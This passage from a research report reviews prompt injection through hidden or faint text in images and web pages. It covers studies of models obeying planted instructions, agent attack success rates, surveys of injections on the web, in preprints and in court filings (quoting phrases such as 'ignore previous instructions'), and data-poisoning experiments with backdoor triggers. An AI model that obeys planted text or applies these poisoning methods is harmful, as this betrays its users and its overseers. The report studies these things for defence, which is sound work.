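Commercial developers would also have to consider how the training affects other tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's score on DocVQA, a test of answering questions about documents, fell from 95.9 to 93.0 after training with the new method and to 64.7 after ordinary training. A company might accept such losses in a moderation system but not in a general-purpose product.

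The evidence is mixed on whether the skill carries over to other kinds of picture. Gao and colleagues found that their gains did not extend to tasks with a different visual style. But the trained Qwen3.5-9B improved on two outside collections of difficult images, AdvOCR and HC-Bench, rising from 3.7% to 66.7% on AdvOCR. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built AdvOCR from images that leading models failed on, which partly explains why untrained models score low on it.

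### Size makes little difference

Qwen3-VL-235B has 26 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but scored 24.4, slightly below the 26.5 that the smaller model scored before its training. The two belong to different generations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that both scored zero on hidden text. But a test can't detect small differences between models when they all score zero.

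*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports experiments that added vision to text-only language models of up to 743 billion parameters by training about 50 million new parameters and leaving the language models unchanged. Perception of single images stopped improving early as the language models grew. The experiments used ordinary images and did not test hidden text, but the result is consistent with the finding that a larger language model does little to improve what the system can see.

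Squint Text, like small print, can therefore become readable to a model in a single training run, without the model getting larger. An organisation that watches only for larger models or higher resolution would miss such a change.

### HC-Bench and its human readers

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 artificial pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, each read at most one of the 56 texts when asked what the pictures contained. Later studies used the same texts to test newer models and new methods.

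| Reader | Training or help | Hidden texts read |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Could squint | 35.7% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 5.4% each |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Squint Text training | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 4.5% |
| VACoT-3B, built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Training, and could process the image again | 74.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | None | 5.4% |
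| Qwen2-VL-2B | Seven versions of each picture | 96.4% |

Two readers in the Squint Text study missed nearly two thirds of the HC-Bench texts, although Li and colleagues had written that people find such hidden content instinctively. HC-Bench is therefore poor evidence of a gap between people and models, since much of its text is hard for both. The Squint Text pictures are better evidence because people could read almost all of them.

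VACoT-3B read about twice as large a share of the texts as the two people did. With only two readers, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training can teach a model to read some text that few people can. A human reviewer could then approve a picture without noticing words that the model would read.

The 96.4% for Qwen2-VL-2B probably overstates how well it could read. Chen and Soydaner counted a text as read if the model succeeded on any of the seven versions. They also followed Li and colleagues' rules, under which a model that fails the first question is asked a second one that includes the hidden word, so it could pass by agreeing that the word was there. Every picture in HC-Bench has something hidden in it, so the test can't show whether a model would also agree when nothing is hidden.

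The same scoring rules may explain why two studies got different results with reduced images. Li and colleagues reported that their eleven models recognised 91% to 100% of the texts when the pictures were made much smaller. In the Squint Text study, which required a transcription, no untrained model read more than 33.9% at reduced size. The studies also used different image sizes and models, so scoring may not fully explain the gap.

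### Reading on request

In all of these studies, researchers asked models about an image's contents or told them to transcribe its text. A model doing other work, such as describing a photograph or filling in a form, might give hidden words less attention. The hidden texts were mostly advertisements, single words and short phrases. None of the studies measured whether a model obeys an instruction it has newly learned to read.

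The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B would suit such a test because they differ only in their extra training. Researchers could give both versions pictures containing harmless hidden instructions and count how often each follows them. They would also need to show both versions the same instructions in plain type, in case the extra training had changed how readily the model obeys any text.

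## Does a model that reads a hidden instruction also obey it?

A model that can read a hidden instruction often does not obey it. In tests published in 2025, several small models could read an instruction in a picture but almost never followed it, while some larger models followed it most of the time. In other studies, small models were the easiest to mislead. The results conflict partly because the studies set different tasks and partly because some models have had more training in resisting such instructions. Anthropic's models became much harder to hijack during 2026 even as they got better at reading images.

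### Small models that read but did not follow

The preliminary experiment in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* used versions of one tiger photograph with different instructions written on them. One instruction was to say hello instead of describing the picture, and another was to act as if the animal were a cat. All the models could report the words when asked. The six models with 32 billion parameters or fewer ignored both instructions, Llava-72B and Qwen-VL-Max followed only the first, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed both. Two instructions on one picture are too few to reliably estimate how often a model obeys, and size may not explain the differences because the models also differed in training.

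Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. They asked 12 open models about the type, colour, number or size of objects in 2,000 photographs. Text in each picture told the model to answer with a particular word instead, and the instruction succeeded only if the model's answer was exactly that word. These are the success rates when the word was "sorry", with each model's parameters in billions (B).

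| Model family | Smallest model | Middle sizes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0% (7B) | 0% (13B and 34B) | 68.8% (72B) |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.1% (8B) | 26.3% (38B) | 1.6% (78B) |
| Ovis2 | 9.1% (8B) | 39.0% (16B) | 14.3% (34B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.3% (7B) | – | 90.3% (72B) |

In each family, the smallest model obeyed the hidden instructions least often or tied for least often, but obedience did not rise steadily with size. In two families, it peaked at a middle size and then fell.

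When Cheng and colleagues asked the models to copy out the instruction, the small ones had high success rates, even though only an exact copy counted. An inability to read therefore doesn't explain their low rates of obeying it. They may have been poor at switching away from the user's question. If so, their resistance was a side effect of limited ability, and a successor that follows instructions better could lose it.

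Obedience also depended on which word the models were instructed to say. On a smaller set of pictures, when the word was "sorry", GPT-4o said it in 60.0% of trials and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.5%. When the word was "suicide", the rates fell to 0.5% and 1.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B still said it in 79.5% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could presumably read both words equally well, so the drop probably reflects their safety training.

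An older study, *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024), did find a link between reading and obeying. The researchers typed a question about a picture and put text in the picture telling the model to do a different task instead. They tested five models on 500 such cases and counted an attack as successful only if the model did the task in the picture alone and got it right. Attacks succeeded in 15.8% of cases with GPT-4V, 6.6% with Gemini and at most 1.8% with each of three open models.

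The researchers then measured how well the models read text of similar length. Models that read better tended to obey more often, with a correlation of 0.861. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this one falls just short.

The scoring also made weak models look more resistant than they were, because an attack counted as a success only if the model answered the planted task correctly. InstructBLIP, one of the open models, switched to the planted task in 4.4% of cases but answered correctly in only 41% of those, so the attack's success rate was 1.8%. Reading ability can't fully explain GPT-4V's resistance. It could read the text in the pictures well, but it obeyed more often when Kimura and colleagues typed the same instruction instead.

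### Misleading labels and direct commands

Westerhoff and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models that read better can be less susceptible. They photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They asked a model to choose between the object and the word, such as between a clock and a taxi. As a control, they covered the writing and asked again.

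When the writing was covered, nearly every vision-language model chose correctly at least 97% of the time. When it was visible, Gemma 3's accuracy fell to 58.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version, 52.0% for the 12-billion version and 81.7% for the 27-billion version. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8.2. Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that larger language components make a model harder to mislead, but noted that reading scores also rise with size. They cited the correlation that Kimura and colleagues found as contrary evidence.

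Size was not the only influence. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, lost 27.9 points, about twice as many as the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. That LLaVA model did better than the smaller LLaVA models, but size may not be the reason, because it uses a language model from a different family.

Some models appear in both this study and the one by Cheng and colleagues, so their responses to a misleading word can be compared with their responses to a command.

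| Model | Accuracy lost to a misleading word | Obeyed a command to say "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 39.1 points | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 13B | 40.9 points | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 34B | 14.1 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 points | 60.0% |

The small LLaVA models were easy to mislead but never followed the command, while GPT-4o was hard to mislead but usually obeyed. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a misleading label is different from a command. A sticky note reading "taxi" contains no instruction, and a model that reasons well can work out that the object beside it is still a clock. When the text is a command, the same ability to follow instructions that makes a model useful can also make it more likely to comply.

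The form of the question also matters. Westerhoff and colleagues offered the misleading word as one of two possible answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues left the answer open. When Cheng and colleagues shortened their command to just the target word, it had little effect on the models' answers.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 99 encoders and similar vision models without a full language model attached. Model size made no clear difference to susceptibility, but models with smaller patches were generally more susceptible. Among six models trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel patches kept 74.7% accuracy, while those with 14-pixel patches kept 61.9% to 70.9%. Smaller patches may preserve more of the writing, although these models also differed in size.

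A complete system's behaviour is hard to predict from its encoder. The researchers built a version of LLaVA with an encoder that was less affected by the sticky notes. When tested alone, this encoder lost 25 points, compared with 65 for the usual one. But the complete system lost 44 points, slightly more than the 42 lost by the original LLaVA. The researchers built only one small model this way and did not tune its training, so a more careful combination might do better.

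### Legibility and compliance

In the studies so far, the text was mostly easy to read. Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) varied its legibility in *Reading Between the Pixels*. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into images and gave them to four models. GPT-4o judged whether each model had complied.

A typed message told the models to follow the instructions in the image, so the study measures whether a model refuses a harmful request, not whether it obeys stray text that its user never mentioned.

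Very small type sharply lowered compliance.

| Model | Smallest type | Highest rate at any size | Same requests as typed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 75.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

Once the text was comfortably legible, making it larger had little effect on compliance. We'd expect this if a model has to read a request before it can comply, and whether it then complies depends on its training. Mistral Large 3 complied with about three quarters of the legible requests and GPT-4o with fewer than one in twelve, so a gain in legibility would increase Mistral Large 3's compliance far more than GPT-4o's.

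The table also allows a rough estimate of the share of requests in the smallest type that each model could read. If a model complies equally often with every request it can read, whatever the type size, this share is approximately its compliance rate for the smallest type divided by its highest compliance rate. That gives about 4% for GPT-4o, 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20% for Mistral Large 3 and 50% for Qwen3-VL-4B. The figures for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL fit the eye-chart results, in which Qwen3-VL read smaller letters. The estimate is crude because a model can read only part of a request, and that part may be enough to trigger compliance or a refusal.

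Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried to predict compliance from the images. They used two models that each turn text and images into embeddings, lists of numbers that should be close together when the content is similar. For each request, they measured the distance between the image's embedding and the embedding of the same words as plain text.

Models complied more often when the match was closer. Across the 12 type sizes, the correlation between average distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the models. The pattern also held when the researchers damaged the images, such as by adding blur or noise. Heavy blur cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rate from 18.0% to 0.7%.

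These correlations are less informative than they look because they compare averages for whole groups of images, and type size affects both the distance and the models' ability to read. They don't show that the distance could predict which individual images would succeed. The distance might still quickly indicate that an image has become easier to read, but it can't replace testing whether a particular model obeys.

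### One hundred instructions from real websites

The instructions in all these studies came from researchers, but Khodayari and colleagues tested ones that people had put on real websites. They randomly chose 100 different injections from their web survey and gave each one, inside its original page, to 13 language models in four formats, making 5,200 runs in total. They asked the models to summarise the page each time and checked every answer by hand.

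| Type of model | Number of models | Obeyed the injection | Flagged the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 3 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 5 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 3 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 2 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6% of the total. Small models were the most susceptible, the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found, but susceptibility did not fall steadily with size, because medium models obeyed less often than large ones. The differences among the larger groups are based on very few cases. The large open models obeyed 14 times, and the closed models, of which there were only two, obeyed 5 times.

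One possible reason for the reversal is that all four formats were text, so no model had to read an image. Small language models get plenty of training in following typed instructions, but small vision-language models may get much less in following instructions inside a picture. Summarising a long web page also gives a weak model more chances to stray from its original task than answering a short question about a photograph.

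The format of the page mattered at least as much as the type of model. When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, models obeyed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs. The rate was 1.1% for both HTML and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% for the server's full response, including its headers. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8.0%.

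Khodayari and colleagues think the page's structure helps models recognise an injection. HTML can show that a sentence is in a comment or that the page's styling hides it from people. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other part of the article.

Some of the rates are low partly because runs failed, not only because models resisted the instructions. HTML pages and full server responses were often too long for a model to process, and 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of server-response runs ended in errors, compared with 0.7% for plain text. Errors don't explain most of the difference between HTML and plain text, though, because the rate for HTML would be only about 1.4% even if the failed runs were excluded.

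The plain-text figure may be too low. Removing a page's code normally also removes its comments and headers, where many of the injections in the survey were hidden. Some of the plain-text runs may therefore have contained no injection.

A picture has no HTML to show that a line of text is hidden. A model might treat faint or oddly placed words as a similar warning sign, but these experiments included no images, so they didn't test this. If models rely on page structure to recognise injections, they would have one fewer cue for recognising an instruction in a picture.

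Models that flagged an injection rarely followed it. In six of the 838 runs in which a model flagged one (less than 1%), it complied anyway, for example by switching to German or by giving the requested output along with a warning. An organisation that counts warnings as successful defences would miss these cases.

Whoever wrote these injections presumably had no chance to adapt them to the models in the experiment, just as someone who plants text for a future model can't test it on that model first. The low rates are therefore encouraging, although they apply to summaries of web pages and not to agents that can act.

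### Injection rates for agents

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported results from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

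If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate after n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ

If the attempts were independent, the success rate would reach 79% after only eight. The actual rate was slightly lower than that after 200, so the attempts can't have been independent. Some test cases were probably easy to attack, while nearly every attempt failed on others.

For a latent injection, the first-attempt rate is usually more relevant, because the injection's writer gets no feedback. Even that rate may be too high, since attackers in such tests can use techniques already known to work. Anthropic, for example, has used an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to be effective. But an agent that visits many pages may encounter many planted texts, and each is another attempt.

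Later models were far better at resisting prompt injection on graphical interfaces. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives these success rates for a single attempt to attack a model operating a computer.

| Model | With extended thinking | With standard thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

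Even among models from one company, susceptibility did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.6, was somewhat harder to attack. But Mythos Preview, which is more capable than either, had an attack success rate more than 40 times lower than that of Opus 4.6.

Progress since then has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, but that it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's clearest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting injections during coding, computer use and web browsing.

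The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. It also reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so it may reflect protections outside the model.

The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent would meet, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. But they are not a random sample, and attackers will look for methods the test left out.

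The differences between companies also suggest that training affects resistance to prompt injection more than general ability does. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports results for 14 models on an agent red-teaming benchmark, which tests whether attackers can make a model misuse its tools. After 100 attempts, the attackers' success rate was 4.8% for Mythos Preview and as high as 75.6% for Google's Gemini models, the most vulnerable group. A capable model can still be easy to attack if its developer has worked less, or less successfully, on this resistance.

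In the invented example at the start of this report, obedience had to fall 60-fold to cancel the effect of better reading. Anthropic's reduction from 17.8% to 0.43% is about 41-fold. In that example, a 41-fold reduction would leave the chance of harm about 1.5 times as high as before, instead of 60 times.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model's resistance to instructions in clear text carries over to text it has only just learned to read. A model that has learned to resist a clearly printed command on a web page might respond differently when it reads the same command in faint or distorted letters, which may look less like its training examples. Developers could test this by comparing the model's responses to hidden and plain instructions, as they could for the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

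They would need to repeat the check for each new model, because reading ability keeps changing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported further improvements in vision in November, four months after the release of Opus 5. An older model's injection rate can't show how its successor will treat text that the older model couldn't read.

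## How much text aimed at AI is already planted, and how long does it last?

People have planted thousands of instructions to AI systems on the public web, but the largest survey so far found them on only about one page in 124,000. Most were crude attempts to make a model produce nonsense, and many had been online for at least a year. The survey covered only text, so it doesn't measure how many instructions are in images, where better AI vision would matter most.

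### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public web archive to which a non-profit of the same name adds billions of pages about once a month. They processed roughly half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, such as www.example.com).

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They took the first phrases from earlier research and industry reports, then generated variants by swapping in synonyms.

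The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Most were harmless text, such as tutorials on prompt injection, which contain the same phrases as real attacks. Two reviewers checked the context of the matches and kept only text that works as an instruction to a model. They confirmed 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

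The full total of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers. The researchers searched these services for injection phrases, so these cases show what injections look like but not how common they are. This limitation affects the host count most, because 1,700 of the 2,042 hosts came from Censys.

Khodayari and colleagues accepted every match in a header as genuine, without manually checking each one. Headers are lines of information that a server sends along with each page and that browsers do not display. The researchers assumed the matches were genuine because such phrases have no standard use in headers. That is plausible, but headers account for 7,887 of the confirmed injections, slightly more than half.

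The true number is probably higher, because the search could miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording. A site could also send instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page.

Injections were most common on sites ranked between 100,000th and one-millionth in popularity, and less common on the top 10,000. Sites for job listings, web hosting and shopping had higher rates even when they were more popular. An agent that looks for jobs or products could therefore encounter more planted text than average.

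### Fewer authors than copies

Khodayari and colleagues grouped injections with nearly the same wording and found 363 templates. Of these, 54 made up 95% of all injections, while 144 appeared only once. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

The number of injections can greatly overstate the number of people planting them. One template, which asks for a story, appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts. Another, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared about once on each of 1,018 hosts. One type of header had nearly the same distribution, with 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. If the header injections and the repeated-string injections are the same cases, a single company or piece of software may account for about half of the hosts in the dataset.

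The security company Forcepoint also found templates shared across several domains, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint took this as a sign of organised tooling rather than isolated experiments, though it found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared templates could also come from people copying a joke or an example they have seen elsewhere.

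### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators planted most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. About 81% were in the operators' own material, 18% were in content that others supply to a platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in users' comments and posts. Those comments and posts were spread over 81 of the 285 hosts, however, so a site can carry an injection that its operator didn't plant.

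The researchers also inferred the purpose of each injection from its wording. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
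| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

There are only 2,042 hosts in total, so at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows. This overlap is consistent with site owners trying to keep scrapers away by feeding them nonsense. Other owners tell AI systems not to train on a page. Injections that reveal AI visitors often ask the model to include a particular word in its answer, for instance on a sign-up form.

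Openly hostile instructions were much rarer. The first row includes 157 attempts to make a system run a command, such as one that deletes files or a database. Another 48 injections, in the promotion category, recommended a job candidate. Criminals have also tried to make money this way. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

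Instructions meant to protect a service can still be unsafe for an AI agent to follow. Alibaba Cloud, the computing division of the Chinese company Alibaba, had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company said the prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and said in December that it would stop sending them. An agent that obeyed could have disclosed its user's data.

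### What visitors can see

About 70% of the 15,387 injections were in headers, comments in a page's code and other material that a browser never displays. The other 4,608 were in page elements that a browser could display, so Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in January 2026. They found 2,703 injections hidden by the page's styling and 236 that were visible. The two hidden groups make up just over 87% of the total.

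The researchers couldn't assess another 11%, mostly because the text had gone. Among the injections whose visibility they could establish, 98% were hidden.

But their definition of "hidden" is broad. It includes text whose contrast with the background is below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. Mid-grey letters on white can fall just below this ratio and still be readable for most people. The definition also includes text outside the visible part of the page, some of which a visitor might reach by scrolling. So the 87% probably includes some text that an attentive visitor could read, though this doesn't affect the 70% that browsers never display.

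A model that works from a page's code can already read most of these hidden instructions, so they are not latent for it. Faint text is the most likely to be latent, because an agent that works from screenshots might miss it now and read it later. The researchers counted 2,397 cases that relied on colour or contrast, but did not separate faint text from text in exactly the background colour. Better vision wouldn't help an agent read text that exactly matches the background, because a screenshot contains no trace of it.

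### How long the text lasts

To find out how old the injections were, Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for earlier copies of the 9,676 affected Common Crawl pages.

| Time before October 2025 | Archived copies found | Copies that already held an injection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 66% |

The researchers started with pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards, so their sample excludes any page whose owner had removed an injection before then. The table therefore doesn't show that two thirds of injections survive for a year.

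Suppose that 1,000 pages held an injection in October 2024 and that their owners removed the injections from 900 of them within a year. Meanwhile, people added injections to 50 other pages. A survey in October 2025 would find 150 affected pages, and 100 of them (67%) would have held an injection a year earlier, even though only 10% of the original injections had survived.

The 66% measures how old the existing injections are. It shows that thousands of pages had carried planted text for at least a year, although the archive doesn't prove that the text was there throughout. Because the figure counts pages rather than decisions to plant text, and there are 34 affected pages per host on average, a few large sites could strongly influence it.

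The January 2026 check is the only forward-looking evidence in the study. Of the 4,608 injections in displayable page elements, the researchers could no longer find 1,583, or 34%, about three months after the October crawl. Another 2% were on pages they could not load. The losses were spread across 95 of the 298 hosts involved.

Some of the missing text disappeared because a job listing closed or a form changed. In other cases, the site may have shown different content to the researchers' automated browser. They reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked by hand, but still described this group as ambiguous. The 34% is therefore only a rough measure of how much text was removed. It also excludes headers, which may change less often than a page's content.

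The two sets of figures suggest that some injections last much longer than others. If 34% disappeared every three months and people replaced them at a steady rate, about 19% (0.66⁴) of the injections online at any time would be at least a year old, but the archive figure is 66%. The two figures cover different groups of injections, so they don't have to match. Still, a mix of texts that disappear with a job advert after a few weeks and texts that stay online for years would explain much of the gap.

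A planted text can reach several new models within a year. Removing it from a live page leaves older copies in place, because Common Crawl and the Internet Archive keep past snapshots.

### Signs of growth

Google searched several versions of the Common Crawl archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. Most of what they found fell into categories such as pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. The malicious cases included attempts to steal data and delete files, but these were unsophisticated, and many looked like experiments.

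Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the 32% rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. If the same growth continued for a year, the number would triple, but two points in time are too few to establish a trend. The archive also leaves out most social media, where other researchers have seen injections.

Later surveys show that most text aimed at AI is not an injection. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites that sent headers meant for AI systems, and 7,271 of these included pointers to other resources. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, of which 22 were pranks. Three Claude models ignored her test headers by default, but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

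The headers also showed that some sites treat AI visitors differently. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of those sites had classified the crawler as one. A site that can do this could send an AI agent text that nobody else receives. No crawl can measure this reliably, because a site may treat a known crawler differently from an agent working for a customer.

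Another channel is llms.txt, a file that gives language models a short guide to a website, which the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files and mentions injections in only "a few". Common Crawl's fuller report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, found that 68% of the files came from templates, mostly those of website builders and search-optimisation plugins, and that about 7% contained terms on usage or rights.

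| Survey | Material searched | Injections found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, October 2025 | 12,075 on 285 hosts |
| Google | Several crawls, up to February 2026 | No counts, but malicious cases up 32% |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | "A few" |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, September 2026 | 30 sites |

These results can't show whether injections became more common between 2025 and 2026, because the surveys searched different material and used different definitions. All of them found that injections are rare. Many may also go unread. Common Crawl cites an industry study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

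### Manuscripts and court filings

The web surveys focused on pages and their accompanying files, so the evidence on documents comes from individual cases. In the best-known case, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints in 2025. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Zhicheng Lin, 2025) examined 18 such manuscripts, with instructions ranging from simple demands for a positive review to detailed guidance on how to assess the paper.

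Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejected this explanation because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap only has to make an AI leave a harmless sign that it wrote the review, such as the unusual words some websites ask for, rather than praise the paper.

The tiny white text in the Connecticut court motion of July 2026 had a similar aim, instructing AI models to agree with the filing. None of these reports gives the share of manuscripts or filings that contain hidden instructions.

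Planted text may last longer in documents than on web pages. Preprint servers usually keep old versions after an author uploads a corrected one, and courts keep filings as records. A later model could therefore receive a planted line years after someone discovered it.

### The missing count of images

None of these surveys looked for instructions inside images. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may understate the risk for agents that work from screenshots. No published survey appears to have checked web images for text addressed to AI systems. The 1,076 moderation images can't show how common such text is, because researchers selected them for their text.

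Images would be harder to survey than web pages. A computer can quickly search a page for thousands of phrases at once, but in an image it first has to find and read the text. The survey would also miss any text the software couldn't read, including latent instructions.

Researchers could still measure how often legible text in images addresses an AI system, which would at least show whether people plant instructions there. They could also estimate how many images seem to contain text that nobody has managed to transcribe. A first estimate of that number may be possible, because the Squint Text study found that a model's encoder can detect the presence of text far better than its content. If researchers kept the images, they could search them again with each better model.

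### How web pages become training data

Planted text can also affect a model through training. When a model reads a page during a task, the effect normally ends with the task. But training on the page slightly changes the model's parameters, so any effect can appear in unrelated tasks for as long as the model is in use, even when the page is not in its input.

Common Crawl is one of the main sources of training text. It reported that its July 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.5 million hosts, including 603 million addresses it had never visited before. Developers typically extract the text from such pages, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and mix the rest with books, code and other sources.

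These steps remove some planted instructions. More than half of the injections in the web survey were in headers, which are not part of a page's text, so they would normally drop out when a developer extracts that text. Others may remain, but no one has published a count of how many reach a finished training set.

Image datasets often start from the same archive, Common Crawl. LAION, a German non-profit, collected image links from it, along with the descriptions in each page's code. It then used CLIP to keep the pairs whose picture and description seemed to match. The published dataset contains links rather than pictures, so each developer has to download the images again.

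### What poisoning experiments have shown

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that datasets distributed as lists of links were vulnerable to tampering. Whoever controls a linked address can change what later users download, and some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. The researchers calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, another image dataset.

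One of the defences they recommended was a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. With a hash for each image, a user can tell whether a download matches the original. This stops later substitutions, but a latent injection that was already in the picture when LAION collected it would pass the check.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make a model output gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt.

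About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the total. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. It is unclear whether the result holds for much larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing a model's safety training.

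Each of the ten most widespread templates in the web survey appears on more than 250 pages, but this doesn't mean that they have poisoned a model. Souly and colleagues wrote documents that demonstrated the behaviour they wanted the model to learn. In contrast, a web page that contains "ignore all previous instructions" usually carries on with its ordinary content, so the training data shows the command having no effect. They also placed their documents directly in the training data, where no filter could remove them.

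### Text in training images

Text is common in image datasets. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He et al., 2023) found it in about half of the images in LAION-2B, a dataset of more than 2 billion images. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2023) reported that in nearly 40% of LAION's images, the text overlapped significantly with the caption. This is probably partly because LAION used CLIP to select images that matched their captions, and CLIP tends to give higher match scores to images that contain words from their captions.

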